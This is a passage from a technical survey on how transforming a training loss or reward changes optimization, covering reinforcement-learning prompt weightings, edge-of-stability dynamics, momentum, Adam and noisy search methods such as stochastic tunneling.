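| None (base model) | 12.5% | 33.8% | 16.5% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

The choice of weighting changed pass@1 by at most 1.6 points and pass@64 by up to 9.7. Training with GRPO lowered the smaller model's pass@64. None of the models came close to answering every prompt perfectly, so the case in which h does not affect the optimum did not apply.

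Sun and colleagues nevertheless agree with Davis and Recht that the standard optimality theorems for maximum likelihood give no reason to prefer log p in reinforcement learning. Those theorems apply when one estimates a fixed distribution from data, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own data, and the distribution changes as the model learns. In their view, no single weighting is best for every purpose, because the best choice depends on how much the designer values rare successes.

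### When the weighting makes a difference

The benefit of emphasizing hard prompts depends on how many of them remain. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a success rate of about 2.5%. Weightings that favour hard prompts reached about 80%, against 74% for GRPO and RLOO. The methods performed similarly until about 74%, when many puzzles were still hard for the model. But Heckel and colleagues found no notable difference between weightings when they started from models already good at mathematics from supervised training, with success rates of roughly 30% to 40%.

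Part of the gain in the puzzle experiment came from prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong. GRPO ignores these prompts, but the new weightings use them for training. Removing this feature from one of the new methods made it worse, though still better than GRPO.

*SLPO* (2026) reports another case in which the choice hardly mattered. Swapping RLOO for GRPO in two systems that reason without writing out their steps changed pass@1 by less than two points on each of three mathematics benchmarks.

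Even for a single prompt, where h affects only the speed, the best h depends on how time is measured. Heckel and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a weight w(p) makes the success rate p rise at a speed proportional to p(1 − p)w(p). They fix the integral of w over the range of p that training covers and ask which w reaches the target soonest. If time is measured in updates, the answer is GRPO's weight, 1/√(p(1 − p)). But when successes are rare, most of the compute goes into sampling answers until one is right, which takes about 1/p attempts. If time is measured in those attempts, the best weight is 1/(p√(1 − p)), which puts far more emphasis on hard prompts.

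With several prompts, changing h can make training reduce a quantity that it would otherwise increase. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa et al., 2026) examines methods that maximize pass@k directly, for which h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. On any one prompt, the gradient of pass@k is a non-negative multiple of the gradient of pass@1, so the two never conflict. The gradients of the averages over prompts can conflict, because all prompts share the same parameters and an update that helps with one prompt may hurt another. For k = 8, the pass@1 gradient of a prompt with a 1% success rate gets a weight of 7.5, while that of a prompt with a 50% success rate gets 0.06. If updates that help with the hard prompts hurt the others, this weighting can make the average update reduce average pass@1.

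Barakat and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to maximize pass@8. Over five runs of 500 steps, pass@8 on held-out problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the average gradients of pass@1 and pass@8, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and negative when they conflict, fell from 0.03 to −0.25. Transforming the whole loss could not have this effect, because the new gradient would point in the same direction as the old one.

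Choosing which prompts to show the model has the same effect as choosing h, because showing a prompt twice as often doubles its weight. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) makes this point about GRPO and proposes measuring a prompt's difficulty on the arcsine scale. On that scale, a success rate estimated from n answers has a variance of about 1/(4n), whatever the true rate is.

### Rewards with more than two values

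A designer can also transform the reward for each answer before averaging over answers. If answers are only right or wrong, this makes no difference beyond the scale of the reward, because any increasing function on two values is a positive affine transformation. GRPO removes even the scale if ε is negligible, because for each prompt it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any added constant and any positive factor.

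Graded rewards don't have this protection. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes training a model with GRPO to produce answers that a second model, the teacher, can't tell apart from a reference. The reward could be the probability that the teacher assigns to this, or its logarithm. Both rank the answers in the same order but space them differently. In a pilot on mathematics and programming problems, the logarithm raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average and the plain probability by 9.0. Each reward was run only once, with standard errors of about 2 points.

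Heckel and colleagues note that GRPO no longer corresponds to any function h when the rewards are graded. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithmic objective to graded rewards by turning each one into many right-or-wrong rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, a reward above a threshold τ counts as a success at that threshold. Its method, TailRL, maximizes the average of log P(reward > τ) over all thresholds. Averaging the same probabilities without the logarithm gives the expected reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, TailRL has the same objective as MaxRL.

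The gains again came mainly from rare successes. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to click on the right part of a screen. TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but TailRL needed only 8 samples with the smaller model and 4 with the larger one to match RLOO's result with 1,024. In another experiment, a model had to rewrite programs to run faster. The reward was the speed-up, or zero if the new program gave wrong results. Models trained with GRPO or RLOO learned to copy the original program, which reliably gives a reward of 1. Rewrites from the TailRL model failed more often, but their average reward was 2.92. The best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original with TailRL, but no faster with GRPO or RLOO.

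TailRL still depends on the spacing of the reward scale. Weighting some thresholds more than others is equivalent to first applying an increasing transformation to the rewards, so weighting all thresholds equally is also a choice of scale.

### Adding different terms together

Many training losses have the form A + λB, where A and B measure different things, such as the error on a task and a penalty for large parameters. An increasing transformation of the total is harmless, but transforming A alone changes the balance between the terms.

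At a minimum of A + λB, ∇A = −λ∇B, so a small move that lowers B raises A by λ times as much. The weight λ is therefore the exchange rate between A and B. Changing the unit of A without adjusting λ changes this rate by the same factor everywhere. Replacing A with f(A) changes the rate to λ/f′(A), which depends on the current value of A.

For example, let A = (θ − 3)², B = θ² and λ = 1. The total and its square root both have their minimum at θ = 1.5. Taking the root of A alone gives |θ − 3| + θ², whose minimum is at θ = 0.5. At that point f′(A) is 0.2, so the effective exchange rate is 5. Setting λ = 5 in the original formula also gives θ = 0.5. Increasing transformations of the separate terms change which efficient setting training selects, but never which settings are efficient, meaning that no other setting improves one term without worsening another.

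The same problem arises when one model learns several tasks at once. One remedy is to add the logarithms of the task losses. Multiplying a task's loss by a constant then only adds a constant to the total, so the units no longer matter. But the logarithm also fixes the trade-off between tasks by treating a 1% reduction in any task's loss as equally valuable, and it makes each loss's zero point matter. For the task losses 1 + θ² and 1 + (θ − 1)², the plain sum and the sum of logarithms both have their minimum at θ = 0.5.

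| Change to the second task's loss | Minimum of the sum | Minimum of the sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Multiply by 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Add 9 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) avoids setting an exchange rate. It concerns answers that must pass several checks, such as a set of tests for a program. Developers commonly combine the results into one reward, either by requiring an answer to pass every check or by using the fraction of checks it passes. Both rewards are highest for a fully correct answer, but they treat partial successes differently. Suppose there are three checks, and answer A passes the first two, answer B only the first, and answer C only the third. The all-or-nothing reward is zero for all three answers, so they give GRPO no training signal. The fractional reward is ⅔ for A and ⅓ for both B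 and C, which treats the first and third checks as interchangeable and ranks A above C even though C passes a check that A fails.

The alternative is to use only the comparisons that follow from the checks alone. A is better than B because it passes every check that B passes and one more. C passes a check that A fails but fails two that A passes, so the method does not rank A against C. These comparisons do not depend on the weights given to the checks or the scale used to record each result.

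## Finite steps, momentum and per-coordinate scaling

Under gradient flow, replacing L with f(L) changes only the speed along the optimization path. Practical optimizers take finite steps, so this changes the step length instead. Longer steps land on different points and can make training diverge. Most large training runs also use momentum and scale each parameter's update separately, and both affect which transformations of the loss are harmless.

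### The transformation acts on the learning rate

One step of gradient descent on f(L) is

new θ = θ − η f′(L(θ)) ∇L(θ)

A gradient descent step on f(L) with learning rate η is a step on L with learning rate η f′(L). Dividing the learning rate by f′(L) at every step would therefore give exactly the same points as descent on L. If the learning rate stays fixed, the points differ.

For the earlier loss L = ½(x² + 4y²), a step with effective learning rate h multiplies x by 1 − h and y by 1 − 4h, so y shrinks only if 4h is below 2. On any quadratic loss, descent converges if the sharpness is below 2/h and diverges if the sharpness is above 2/h. When h = η = 0.4, this threshold is 5, so descent on L, which has sharpness 4, converges. The table shows runs from (1, 1) with η = 0.4.

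| Loss used | Effective rate at the start | Position after one step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½L | 0.20 | (0.80, 0.20) | Converges |
| L | 0.40 | (0.60, −0.60) | Converges, with y changing sign at every step |
| 2L | 0.80 | (0.20, −2.20) | Diverges |
| L² | 2.00 | (−1.00, −7.00) | Diverges |
| √L | 0.13 | (0.87, 0.49) | Approaches the minimum, then bounces around it |

After ten steps on 2L, x has shrunk to about 0.0000001 and y has grown to about 2,656. The effective rate for L² is 0.8L, so descent on L² converges if it starts where L is below 0.625. For √L, the effective rate is 0.2/√L, which grows without limit near the minimum. Descent on √L reduces L to about 0.02 after four steps, but L jumps to 0.24 on the fifth. After that, y keeps alternating between about −0.35 and 0.22.

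Perplexity and cross-entropy differ in the same way. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a gradient step on perplexity is longer than one on cross-entropy by a factor equal to the current perplexity. This factor is 50,000 for a model that starts by guessing uniformly among 50,000 words and falls to 10 when its perplexity reaches 10, so no fixed learning rate can compensate for it throughout training.

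For short steps, descent on L stays close to gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², and doubling L quadruples the second term.

### Real training reaches the threshold

Moderate changes to the loss would matter little if the sharpness always stayed well below 2/η, but Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that it usually doesn't. When they trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set, the sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η and then hovered there or slightly above. They named the rise *progressive sharpening* and the later regime the *edge of stability*.

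In one run, a small network learned to classify 5,000 images with η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200. After the sharpness crossed 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature. The oscillations grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then began falling again, with frequent small rises, whereas on a quadratic loss the oscillations would have kept growing.

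In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, and the sharpness immediately began to climb again. Multiplying the loss by ⅔ at that point would have changed the steps in the same way. Training on 2L with an unchanged learning rate η holds the sharpness of L near 1/η instead of 2/η, so runs on L and 2L pass through different regions.

Smaller steps can avoid the threshold, but they often have to be impractically small. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of one standard image classifier rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 to stay below the threshold throughout.

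These experiments used the full data set at each step. With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a particular value, although large steps and small batches keep it lower. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a measure of curvature that takes little compute. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), progressive sharpening happens only if the sharpness would stabilize above its initial level and the effective learning rate allows it to rise.

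### Descent on the square root of the loss

Even an arbitrarily small learning rate does not always make f(L) equivalent to L. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, proved that the equivalence fails for √L when the minima form a continuous set, like the floor of a valley. Their theorem assumes that the minimum loss is zero and that the loss curves upwards in the directions leading out of the valley.

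Descent on √L then has two phases. In the first, it tracks gradient flow until its distance from the valley floor is of order η. In the second, it jumps back and forth across the valley while slowly drifting along the floor towards lower sharpness. The proof occasionally adds a tiny amount of noise, but in the experiments descent behaved as predicted without it.

They illustrate the drift with the loss

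L = (1 + x²)y²

Every point with y = 0 is a minimum, and its sharpness is 2(1 + x²), so the flattest minimum is at x = 0. Gradient flow from (1, 1) ends at about (0.75, 0), whether it runs on L or √L. Gradient descent on L with step size η = 0.01 stops near the same point.

The square root is √(1 + x²)·|y|, whose slope in the y direction does not shrink as y approaches zero. Descent on √L reaches the valley floor after about 75 steps but cannot settle there, because each step moves y by about η√(1 + x²) and jumps over the floor. Since |y| is not zero, the gradient also has a small x component, which reduces x by about η²x/2 per step on average. With η = 0.01, halving x takes about 14,000 steps.

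A smaller learning rate slows the drift but does not remove it. Reaching the valley floor takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and drifting along it takes a number proportional to 1/η². Gradient flow stops at the floor, so it does not include the drift. The usual equivalence between L and √L therefore holds only until the parameters get close to the floor.

Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that every step has length η. It moves through the same points for L and f(L) because the factor f′(L) cancels. But its steps do not get shorter near a minimum, so it too eventually jumps back and forth across the valley and drifts towards lower sharpness.

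### A continuous model of the bouncing

Since gradient flow cannot oscillate in this way, Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, propose a different continuous model. It follows the midpoint of two successive positions and the half-distance between them, as if the parameters were the two ends of a rod. For a single parameter, let Σ be the square of the half-distance, and let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients at the two ends. Leaving out a small correction to the first equation, the model is

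d(midpoint)/dt = −(η/2)(g₊ + g₋)

dΣ/dt = (η²/4)(g₊² + g₋²) − 2Σ

One unit of t corresponds to one step of descent. Doubling the loss doubles the right-hand side of the first equation, which reparameterizing time could undo. In the second equation, doubling the loss quadruples the first term but leaves −2Σ unchanged, so no reparameterization of time can compensate.

On a quadratic loss with curvature S and the midpoint at the minimum, the second equation becomes dΣ/dt = (η²S²/2 − 2)Σ, so Σ shrinks if S is below 2/η and grows if S is above it. On a real loss, this growth usually stops because the curvature decreases further from the minimum. For example, the loss 3w² − w⁴/4 has curvature 6 at w = 0, which is above the threshold of 5 for η = 0.4. The model predicts that Σ settles at 1, and gradient descent does alternate between w = 1 and w = −1. Multiplying the loss by 1.2 widens the swings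 to about ±1.35.

Regis and Chewi also test their model on the loss √(1 + (xy)²). This loss is an increasing function of (xy)², with a positive derivative everywhere, so gradient flow follows the same paths on both losses. Both losses have their minima along the two axes, but at (0, y) the sharpness is y² for the square-root loss and 2y² for (xy)².

Suppose η = 0.1, so the threshold is 20, and training starts at (0.1, 4). Gradient flow on either loss ends at about (0, 4), where the sharpness is 16 for the square-root loss and 32 for (xy)². Only the square-root loss has sharpness below the threshold there.

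| Method | Loss √(1 + (xy)²) | Loss (xy)² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | Ends near (0, 4.00) | Ends near (0, 4.00) |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | Ends near (0, 3.99) | Ends near (−1.13, 0) |

On (xy)², x swings from 0.1 to −0.22, 0.48, −1.02 and 1.89. These large values push y down, and descent ends at a minimum on the other axis. In this case f has a positive derivative everywhere, including at the minimum, so the finite step alone accounts for the difference.

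In tests on the square-root loss, the rod model tracked descent closely, while gradient flow went to the nearest minimum however sharp it was. On three small neural networks, including a transformer, the model stayed orders of magnitude closer to descent than gradient flow did. Regis and Chewi started these comparisons after the bouncing had become regular, because no differential equation can follow the sudden jumps that large networks sometimes make.

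### Momentum with fixed friction

Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. In the heavy-ball method, each step is β times the previous step, minus η times the current gradient. The coefficient β is often 0.9. The usual physical picture is a ball that rolls over the loss surface against friction γ:

θ″ + γθ′ + ∇L(θ) = 0

Now multiply the loss by a and measure time as s = √a · t. In the new time the first term becomes aθ″, the second becomes √a γθ′, and the third is a∇L. Dividing by a gives

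θ″ + (γ/√a)θ′ + ∇L(θ) = 0

If the ball starts from rest, multiplying the loss by a has the same effect on its path as dividing the friction by √a. A constant factor therefore changes the path even in continuous time, where there are no finite steps to cause overshooting.

For L = ½(x² + 4y²) with friction γ = 4, a ball released at (1, 1) approaches the minimum without either coordinate crossing zero. On 4L, it follows the path it would take on L with friction 2, and y reaches about −0.16 before it returns toward zero. For a general f, the equivalent friction on L is γ/√f′(L) plus a term that depends on how quickly f′(L) changes, so it varies during the run.

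*Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) connects this equation to the settings of the heavy-ball method. In the continuous approximation, the learning rate and momentum coefficient affect the path only through the single number

η / (1 − β)²

With learning rate η = 0.01 and momentum β = 0.9, the ratio η/(1 − β)² equals 1. Doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling η, which raises the ratio to 2. Returning to the original path without changing η would require lowering β to about 0.86, which brings the ratio back to 1.

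### Momentum with very small steps

If β stays fixed while η shrinks, gradient flow's path returns. Kovachki and Stuart (2019), in *Continuous Time Analysis of Momentum Methods*, prove that the heavy-ball method then approaches

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) / (1 − β)

With momentum β = 0.9, training approximates gradient flow at ten times the speed, and over a fixed stretch of time the error is at most proportional to the step size η. The same theorem applied to f(L) gives gradient flow on f(L), which follows the same path as the flow on L.

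This is consistent with the result for fixed friction. With β = 0.9, a gradient's influence lasts for about ten steps. As η shrinks, the parameters hardly move during those steps, so the average of recent gradients is almost the same as the current gradient. The ratio η/(1 − β)² goes to zero as η shrinks if β is fixed, but stays constant if the friction is fixed, because β then moves towards 1.

Training libraries normally use a fixed β, which makes the effective mass only of order η, so Kovachki and Stuart consider the picture of a rolling ball misleading. They cite David Rumelhart and colleagues, who reported in 1986 that they got the same solutions by removing momentum and lowering the learning rate. But practitioners often choose the largest stable learning rate, where training can differ substantially from gradient flow.

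Momentum also changes the stability threshold. For the heavy-ball method, Cohen and colleagues prove that descent on a quadratic diverges if the sharpness exceeds (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9. The sharpness of the networks they trained with momentum rose to this threshold and then levelled off. Some versions of momentum multiply each new gradient by 1 − β, which raises the threshold to 38/η for the same β. In both cases, doubling the loss L halves the sharpness of L at which training becomes unstable.

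### Adam and constant factors

Adam is a widely used optimizer that gives each parameter its own step size. For each one it keeps m, a running average of the gradient, and v, a running average of the squared gradient. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, the update is

new θ = θ − η m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by a multiplies both m and √v by a. If ε is zero, the factor cancels and Adam moves through the same points. Otherwise, multiplying the loss by a is equivalent to dividing ε by a.

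ε usually has a negligible effect, but not when gradients are tiny. At the first step, a parameter with gradient g moves by η|g|/(|g| + ε). For g = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, this is 0.99η. Dividing the loss by 100 reduces the gradient to 10⁻⁸ and the movement to 0.5η.

The stability threshold also works differently for Adam and similar methods. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, explain that it applies to the sharpness measured after dividing by √v. In their run with RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, this adjusted sharpness hovered around 2/η while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. Doubling the loss doubles both the curvature and √v, so the adjusted sharpness stays the same, and Adam remains stable under the change that made gradient descent diverge in the first example.

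### Factors that change during training

A general f multiplies each gradient by the value of f′(L) at that step, and Adam's running averages retain the factors from earlier steps. With Adam's usual settings, m averages gradients over roughly the last 10 steps, and v averages their squares over roughly the last 1,000. The factor nearly cancels in m/√v if f′(L) hardly changes over 1,000 steps, but if it changes faster, √v lags behind m.

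Suppose one trains on perplexity while cross-entropy falls by 0.1 per 1,000 steps. The factor f′(L) then falls by about 0.01% per step. If the gradient of cross-entropy stays constant, √v ends up about 12% too large for the current factor, while m is almost right. Adam's steps are therefore about 10% shorter than they would be on cross-entropy. In a real run, the direction of the steps can change too, because the running averages weight past factors differently for parameters that had their largest gradients at different times.

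### Scaling each coordinate leaves the path

Adam does not follow gradient flow's path even when its steps are tiny. As the steps shrink with the averaging coefficients held fixed, m approaches the current gradient and √v approaches its absolute value. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient then moves at the same speed. On L = ½(x² + 4y²), Adam starting from (1, 1) moves along the straight line y = x, whereas gradient flow follows y = x⁴.

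Some losses are equivalent for Adam but not for gradient flow. *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines an optimizer as scale-free if multiplying any one coordinate of all the gradients by a positive constant leaves its path unchanged. Adam is scale-free when ε = 0, so it moves through the same points on ½(x² + 4y²) as on ½(x² + y²), although neither loss is an increasing function of the other. Conversely, L and L² have exactly the same path under gradient flow but are only approximately equivalent for Adam.

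Adam also depends on the choice of coordinates, as *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* shows for models that multiply two matrices, U and Vᵀ. Rotating both matrices in the same way leaves their product, and hence the loss, unchanged. Gradient descent from the rotated start gives the same product at every step as from the original one. Adam generally does not, because it squares each entry of the gradient, and those entries depend on the axes.

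The attention layers of a transformer have this symmetry too. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition, using the same data for both members of each pair. The two differed at the start only by a rotation inside each attention head, so they computed the same function. Under Adam, their outputs separated at the first step, and by the end of training the relevant products of weight matrices were 56% apart. Under gradient descent with momentum, each pair continued to match to within rounding error.

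### Nine optimizers on one problem

Singh also compared the solutions that nine optimizers reached on the same loss. The task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random linear measurements, using a product of two 40 × 40 matrices. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, so optimizers can reach different matrices with training loss near zero. Each optimizer ran until its loss fell below 10⁻⁷, at the learning rate that gave it the best recovery.

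The table gives averages over three runs. Recovery error is the distance from the true matrix, relative to that matrix's size. Effective rank measures how widely a solution spreads over different directions. Scalar-Adam is Adam with one average of squared gradients shared by all parameters. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the momentum matrix to 1.

| Optimizer | Respects the rotation symmetry? | Recovery error | Effective rank |
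|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.00 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.13 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.20 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.29 | 6.95 |
| Lion | No | 0.42 | 10.58 |
| Signum | No | 0.45 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.53 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.54 | 10.72 |
| Adam | No | 0.57 | 14.37 |

The four optimizers that respect the symmetry did better than the five that do not, but other tests separated the two groups less clearly. Signum, which uses only the signs of the averaged gradients, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed over a much longer run. On larger matrices, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five sizes. Muon's error was 0.91 at the learning rate that fitted the data fastest. An optimizer can also reach a low error without following gradient flow. Muon beat gradient descent here by growing large and small singular values at similar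 rates, which suits a target of exactly low rank.

Tripling the loss has the same effect on gradient descent as tripling its learning rate, so the learning-rate tests show how much a constant factor in the loss can matter. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.03 increased gradient descent's error from 0.13 to 0.44, and at 0.1 it diverged. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.03.

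To isolate the role of per-coordinate scaling, Singh gradually changed Adam into scalar-Adam while keeping the learning rate and momentum fixed. The error fell from 0.58 to 0.20. It was 0.46 for an intermediate version that used one scale for each row of a matrix, which restored the rotation symmetry but kept different step sizes for different rows. By this measure, breaking the symmetry explains about 30% of Adam's disadvantage, and the remaining differences in step size explain the rest. Those differences also make Adam fast, since scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps to fit the data.

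A further experiment used learning rates down to 10⁻⁶ to test whether Adam's distance from gradient descent was just a finite-step error. The task was to fill in missing entries in four sets of satellite and aerial images. As the steps shrank, scalar-Adam's solutions moved steadily closer to those of gradient descent. Adam's solutions stopped getting closer at a distance hundreds to thousands of times larger than that between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates. Smaller steps therefore cannot close the gap, which comes from the direction in which Adam moves.

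### Gradient clipping and weight decay

Gradient clipping by norm scales the whole gradient down to length c when it is longer than c. With full-batch gradients, this changes only the step length, so in the limit of small steps the path is still that of gradient flow. When the gradient is clipped, f′(L) has no effect on the step.

Clipping each coordinate separately changes the direction. With a limit of 2 per coordinate, the gradient (1, 4) becomes (1, 2). Doubling the loss gives (2, 8), which becomes (2, 2).

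Decoupled weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, separately from the gradient update. Under gradient descent, transforming the loss changes the balance between the decay and the gradient update. For the loss ½(θ − 3)² with a decay strength of 1, training settles at θ = 1.5. Doubling the loss makes it settle at θ = 2, however small the steps are.

AdamW combines Adam with decoupled weight decay. Zhuang and colleagues show that it is scale-free for any decay strength when ε = 0, so a constant factor in the loss still cancels. If the designer instead adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss and uses ordinary Adam, multiplying only the task loss by a constant changes its weight relative to the penalty.

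The table compares the methods assuming that f has a positive derivative everywhere, the gradients come from the full data set, all other settings stay the same and ε is zero. Adding a constant to the loss still makes no difference.

| Method | Effect of a constant factor, aL | Effect of a general f(L) | Path as the steps shrink to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Different steps | Different steps | Gradient flow's |
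| Normalized gradient descent | None | None | Gradient flow's |
| Gradient descent, clipped by norm | None while clipping is active | None while clipping is active | Gradient flow's |
| Momentum with fixed β | Different steps | Different steps | Gradient flow's |
| Momentum with fixed friction | Different path | Different path | Depends on f |
| Scalar-Adam | None | Small if f′(L) changes slowly | Gradient flow's |
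| Adam, AdamW | None | Small if f′(L) changes slowly | Not gradient flow's, but the same for every f |
| Sign of the current gradient | None | None | Not gradient flow's, but the same for every f |
| Gradient descent with decoupled weight decay | Different steps and end point | Different steps and usually a different end point | Depends on f |

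## Random noise and the height of barriers

Gradient flow never moves uphill, so parameters that start in one basin stay there, however low the ridge around it. Random noise can carry them over the ridge. How long this takes depends on the ridge's height above the minimum, which an increasing transformation of the loss can change. Two losses with identical noiseless paths can therefore lead to very different results once training is noisy.

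### Gradient flow with noise of fixed strength

Langevin dynamics adds random kicks to gradient flow:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and the temperature T sets the strength of the kicks. If the loss rises fast enough far from its minima, the parameters settle into a long-run distribution whose density is proportional to

exp(−L(θ)/T)

This is the Gibbs distribution. At T = 0.25, the density at a setting with loss 0 is e⁴, or about 55, times the density at a setting with loss 1.

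Adding a constant to the loss multiplies exp(−L/T) by the same factor everywhere, and normalization cancels that factor. Multiplying the loss by a gives exp(−aL/T), the distribution for L at temperature T/a. The motion on aL at temperature T is also the motion on L at temperature T/a, but a times as fast.

A general f gives a density proportional to exp(−f(L)/T), which can favour different regions than L does. Suppose the parameters can be in one of two flat regions, the first with a loss of 0 and the second with a loss of 1 but 30 times the volume. At T = 0.25, the parameters spend about 65% of their time in the first region under L. Under log(1 + L), the ratio of the first region's density to the second's falls from 55 to 2⁴ = 16, and the first region's share of the time falls to about 35%. As the temperature approaches zero, the distribution concentrates at the lowest loss in both cases.

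Some transformations leave no long-run distribution. Under log(1 + L), the density would be proportional to (1 + L)^(−1/T). For a quadratic loss with n parameters, this has a finite integral only if T is below 2/n, so at T = 0.25 there is no long-run distribution for eight or more parameters. *Improved Langevin Monte Carlo for stochastic optimization via landscape modification* (Choi and Wang, 2023) imposes a condition on the loss to rule this out.

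### Two barriers at the same temperature

At low temperatures, the average time to escape from a minimum is roughly proportional to

exp((loss at the saddle − loss at the minimum) / T)

This is the Arrhenius law, which chemists use for reaction rates. The full formula also contains a factor that depends on the curvature at the minimum and the saddle, but the exponential dominates when T is small.

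The table shows the exponential factors at T = 0.25 for two minima with loss 0, one behind a barrier of height 1 and the other behind a barrier of height 2.

| Loss used | Barrier of height 1 | Barrier of height 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 55 | 2,981 | 55 |
| 2L | 2,981 | 8.9 million | 2,981 |
| log(1 + L) | 16 | 81 | 5 |
| 1 − e^(−L) | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| e^L | 966 | 126 billion | 130 million |

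All five losses have the same minima and the same noiseless paths, but the relative difficulty of the two escapes varies greatly. Doubling the temperature restores the original factors for 2L, but no temperature restores both for log(1 + L). Lowering the temperature to 0.173 brings the first factor back to 55, but the second is then only about 567.

Applying an increasing function to the loss can reverse which of two escapes is harder. Under L, the factor is 403 for climbing from a loss of 3 to 4.5 and 55 for climbing from 0 to 1. Under log(1 + L), these factors become 3.6 and 16.

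The change of clock used for gradient flow explains these results. If the new clock runs at the rate f′(L), Langevin dynamics on f(L) becomes motion down the gradient of L at temperature T/f′(L). For log(1 + L) this temperature is T(1 + L), so the noise is stronger where the loss is higher, which helps the parameters get over the top of a barrier. L and f(L) would give the same motion, apart from the clock, only if one also multiplied the noise variance in the dynamics on f(L) by f′(L).

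### Optimizers that lower the barriers

Some search methods deliberately transform the objective to make barriers easier to cross. They build on simulated annealing, which proposes random changes to a candidate solution. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a change that raises the loss by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that falls slowly during the run. If T falls too fast, the search gets stuck in a poor minimum.

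Wenzel and Hamacher introduced stochastic tunneling in 1999, in *A Stochastic Tunneling Approach for Global Minimization of Complex Potential Energy Landscapes*. Their method replaces the loss with

1 − exp(−γ(L − L₀))

where L₀ is the lowest loss found so far and γ is a positive constant. All minima stay where they were, but no barrier above L₀ can be higher than 1. Each time the search finds a better minimum, L₀ drops and the poorer basins become flatter. Wenzel and Hamacher interpret the method as a search on the original loss with a temperature that rises with the loss.

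They tested stochastic tunneling on several hard problems. One was to assign positive and negative charges to 100 or 500 fixed points to minimize the total energy. They estimated from the error curves that stochastic tunneling was about a hundred times as efficient as simulated annealing. Another was to find sequences of +1s and −1s with little correlation with shifted copies of themselves. For sequences of length 49, stochastic tunneling reached an average energy of 168.7 after 50,000 steps, while simulated annealing was still at 175.5 after a million.

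The advantage of stochastic tunneling over simulated annealing depended on having barriers to cross. In the travelling-salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The two methods did about equally well when a single step could rearrange long stretches of the route. But when a step could only swap neighbouring cities, stochastic tunneling found shorter routes. With 50 cities and ten million steps, its routes had an average length of 6.70, compared with 9.87 for simulated annealing and 5.65 for the best route.

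Choi (2020), in *On the convergence of an improved discrete simulated annealing via landscape modification*, transforms only the part of the loss above a threshold c. In the simplest version, the search uses L/T below the threshold and

c/T + log(1 + (L − c)/T)

above it. With c = 0 and T = 0.25, the chance of accepting a step from loss 0 to loss 1 rises from 1.8% to 20%. Choi proves that the search still finds a global minimum in the long run if the temperature falls slowly enough. The permitted cooling rate depends on the height of the barriers after cutting off everything above c, so it can be faster than in ordinary simulated annealing.

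In Choi's experiment on 1,000 random 50-city travelling-salesman problems, the modified search did at least as well as simulated annealing on 798. Its routes were 1.87% shorter on average, ranging from 9.21% longer to 11.35% shorter. The threshold followed the length of each proposed route, so the transformation kept changing during the run.

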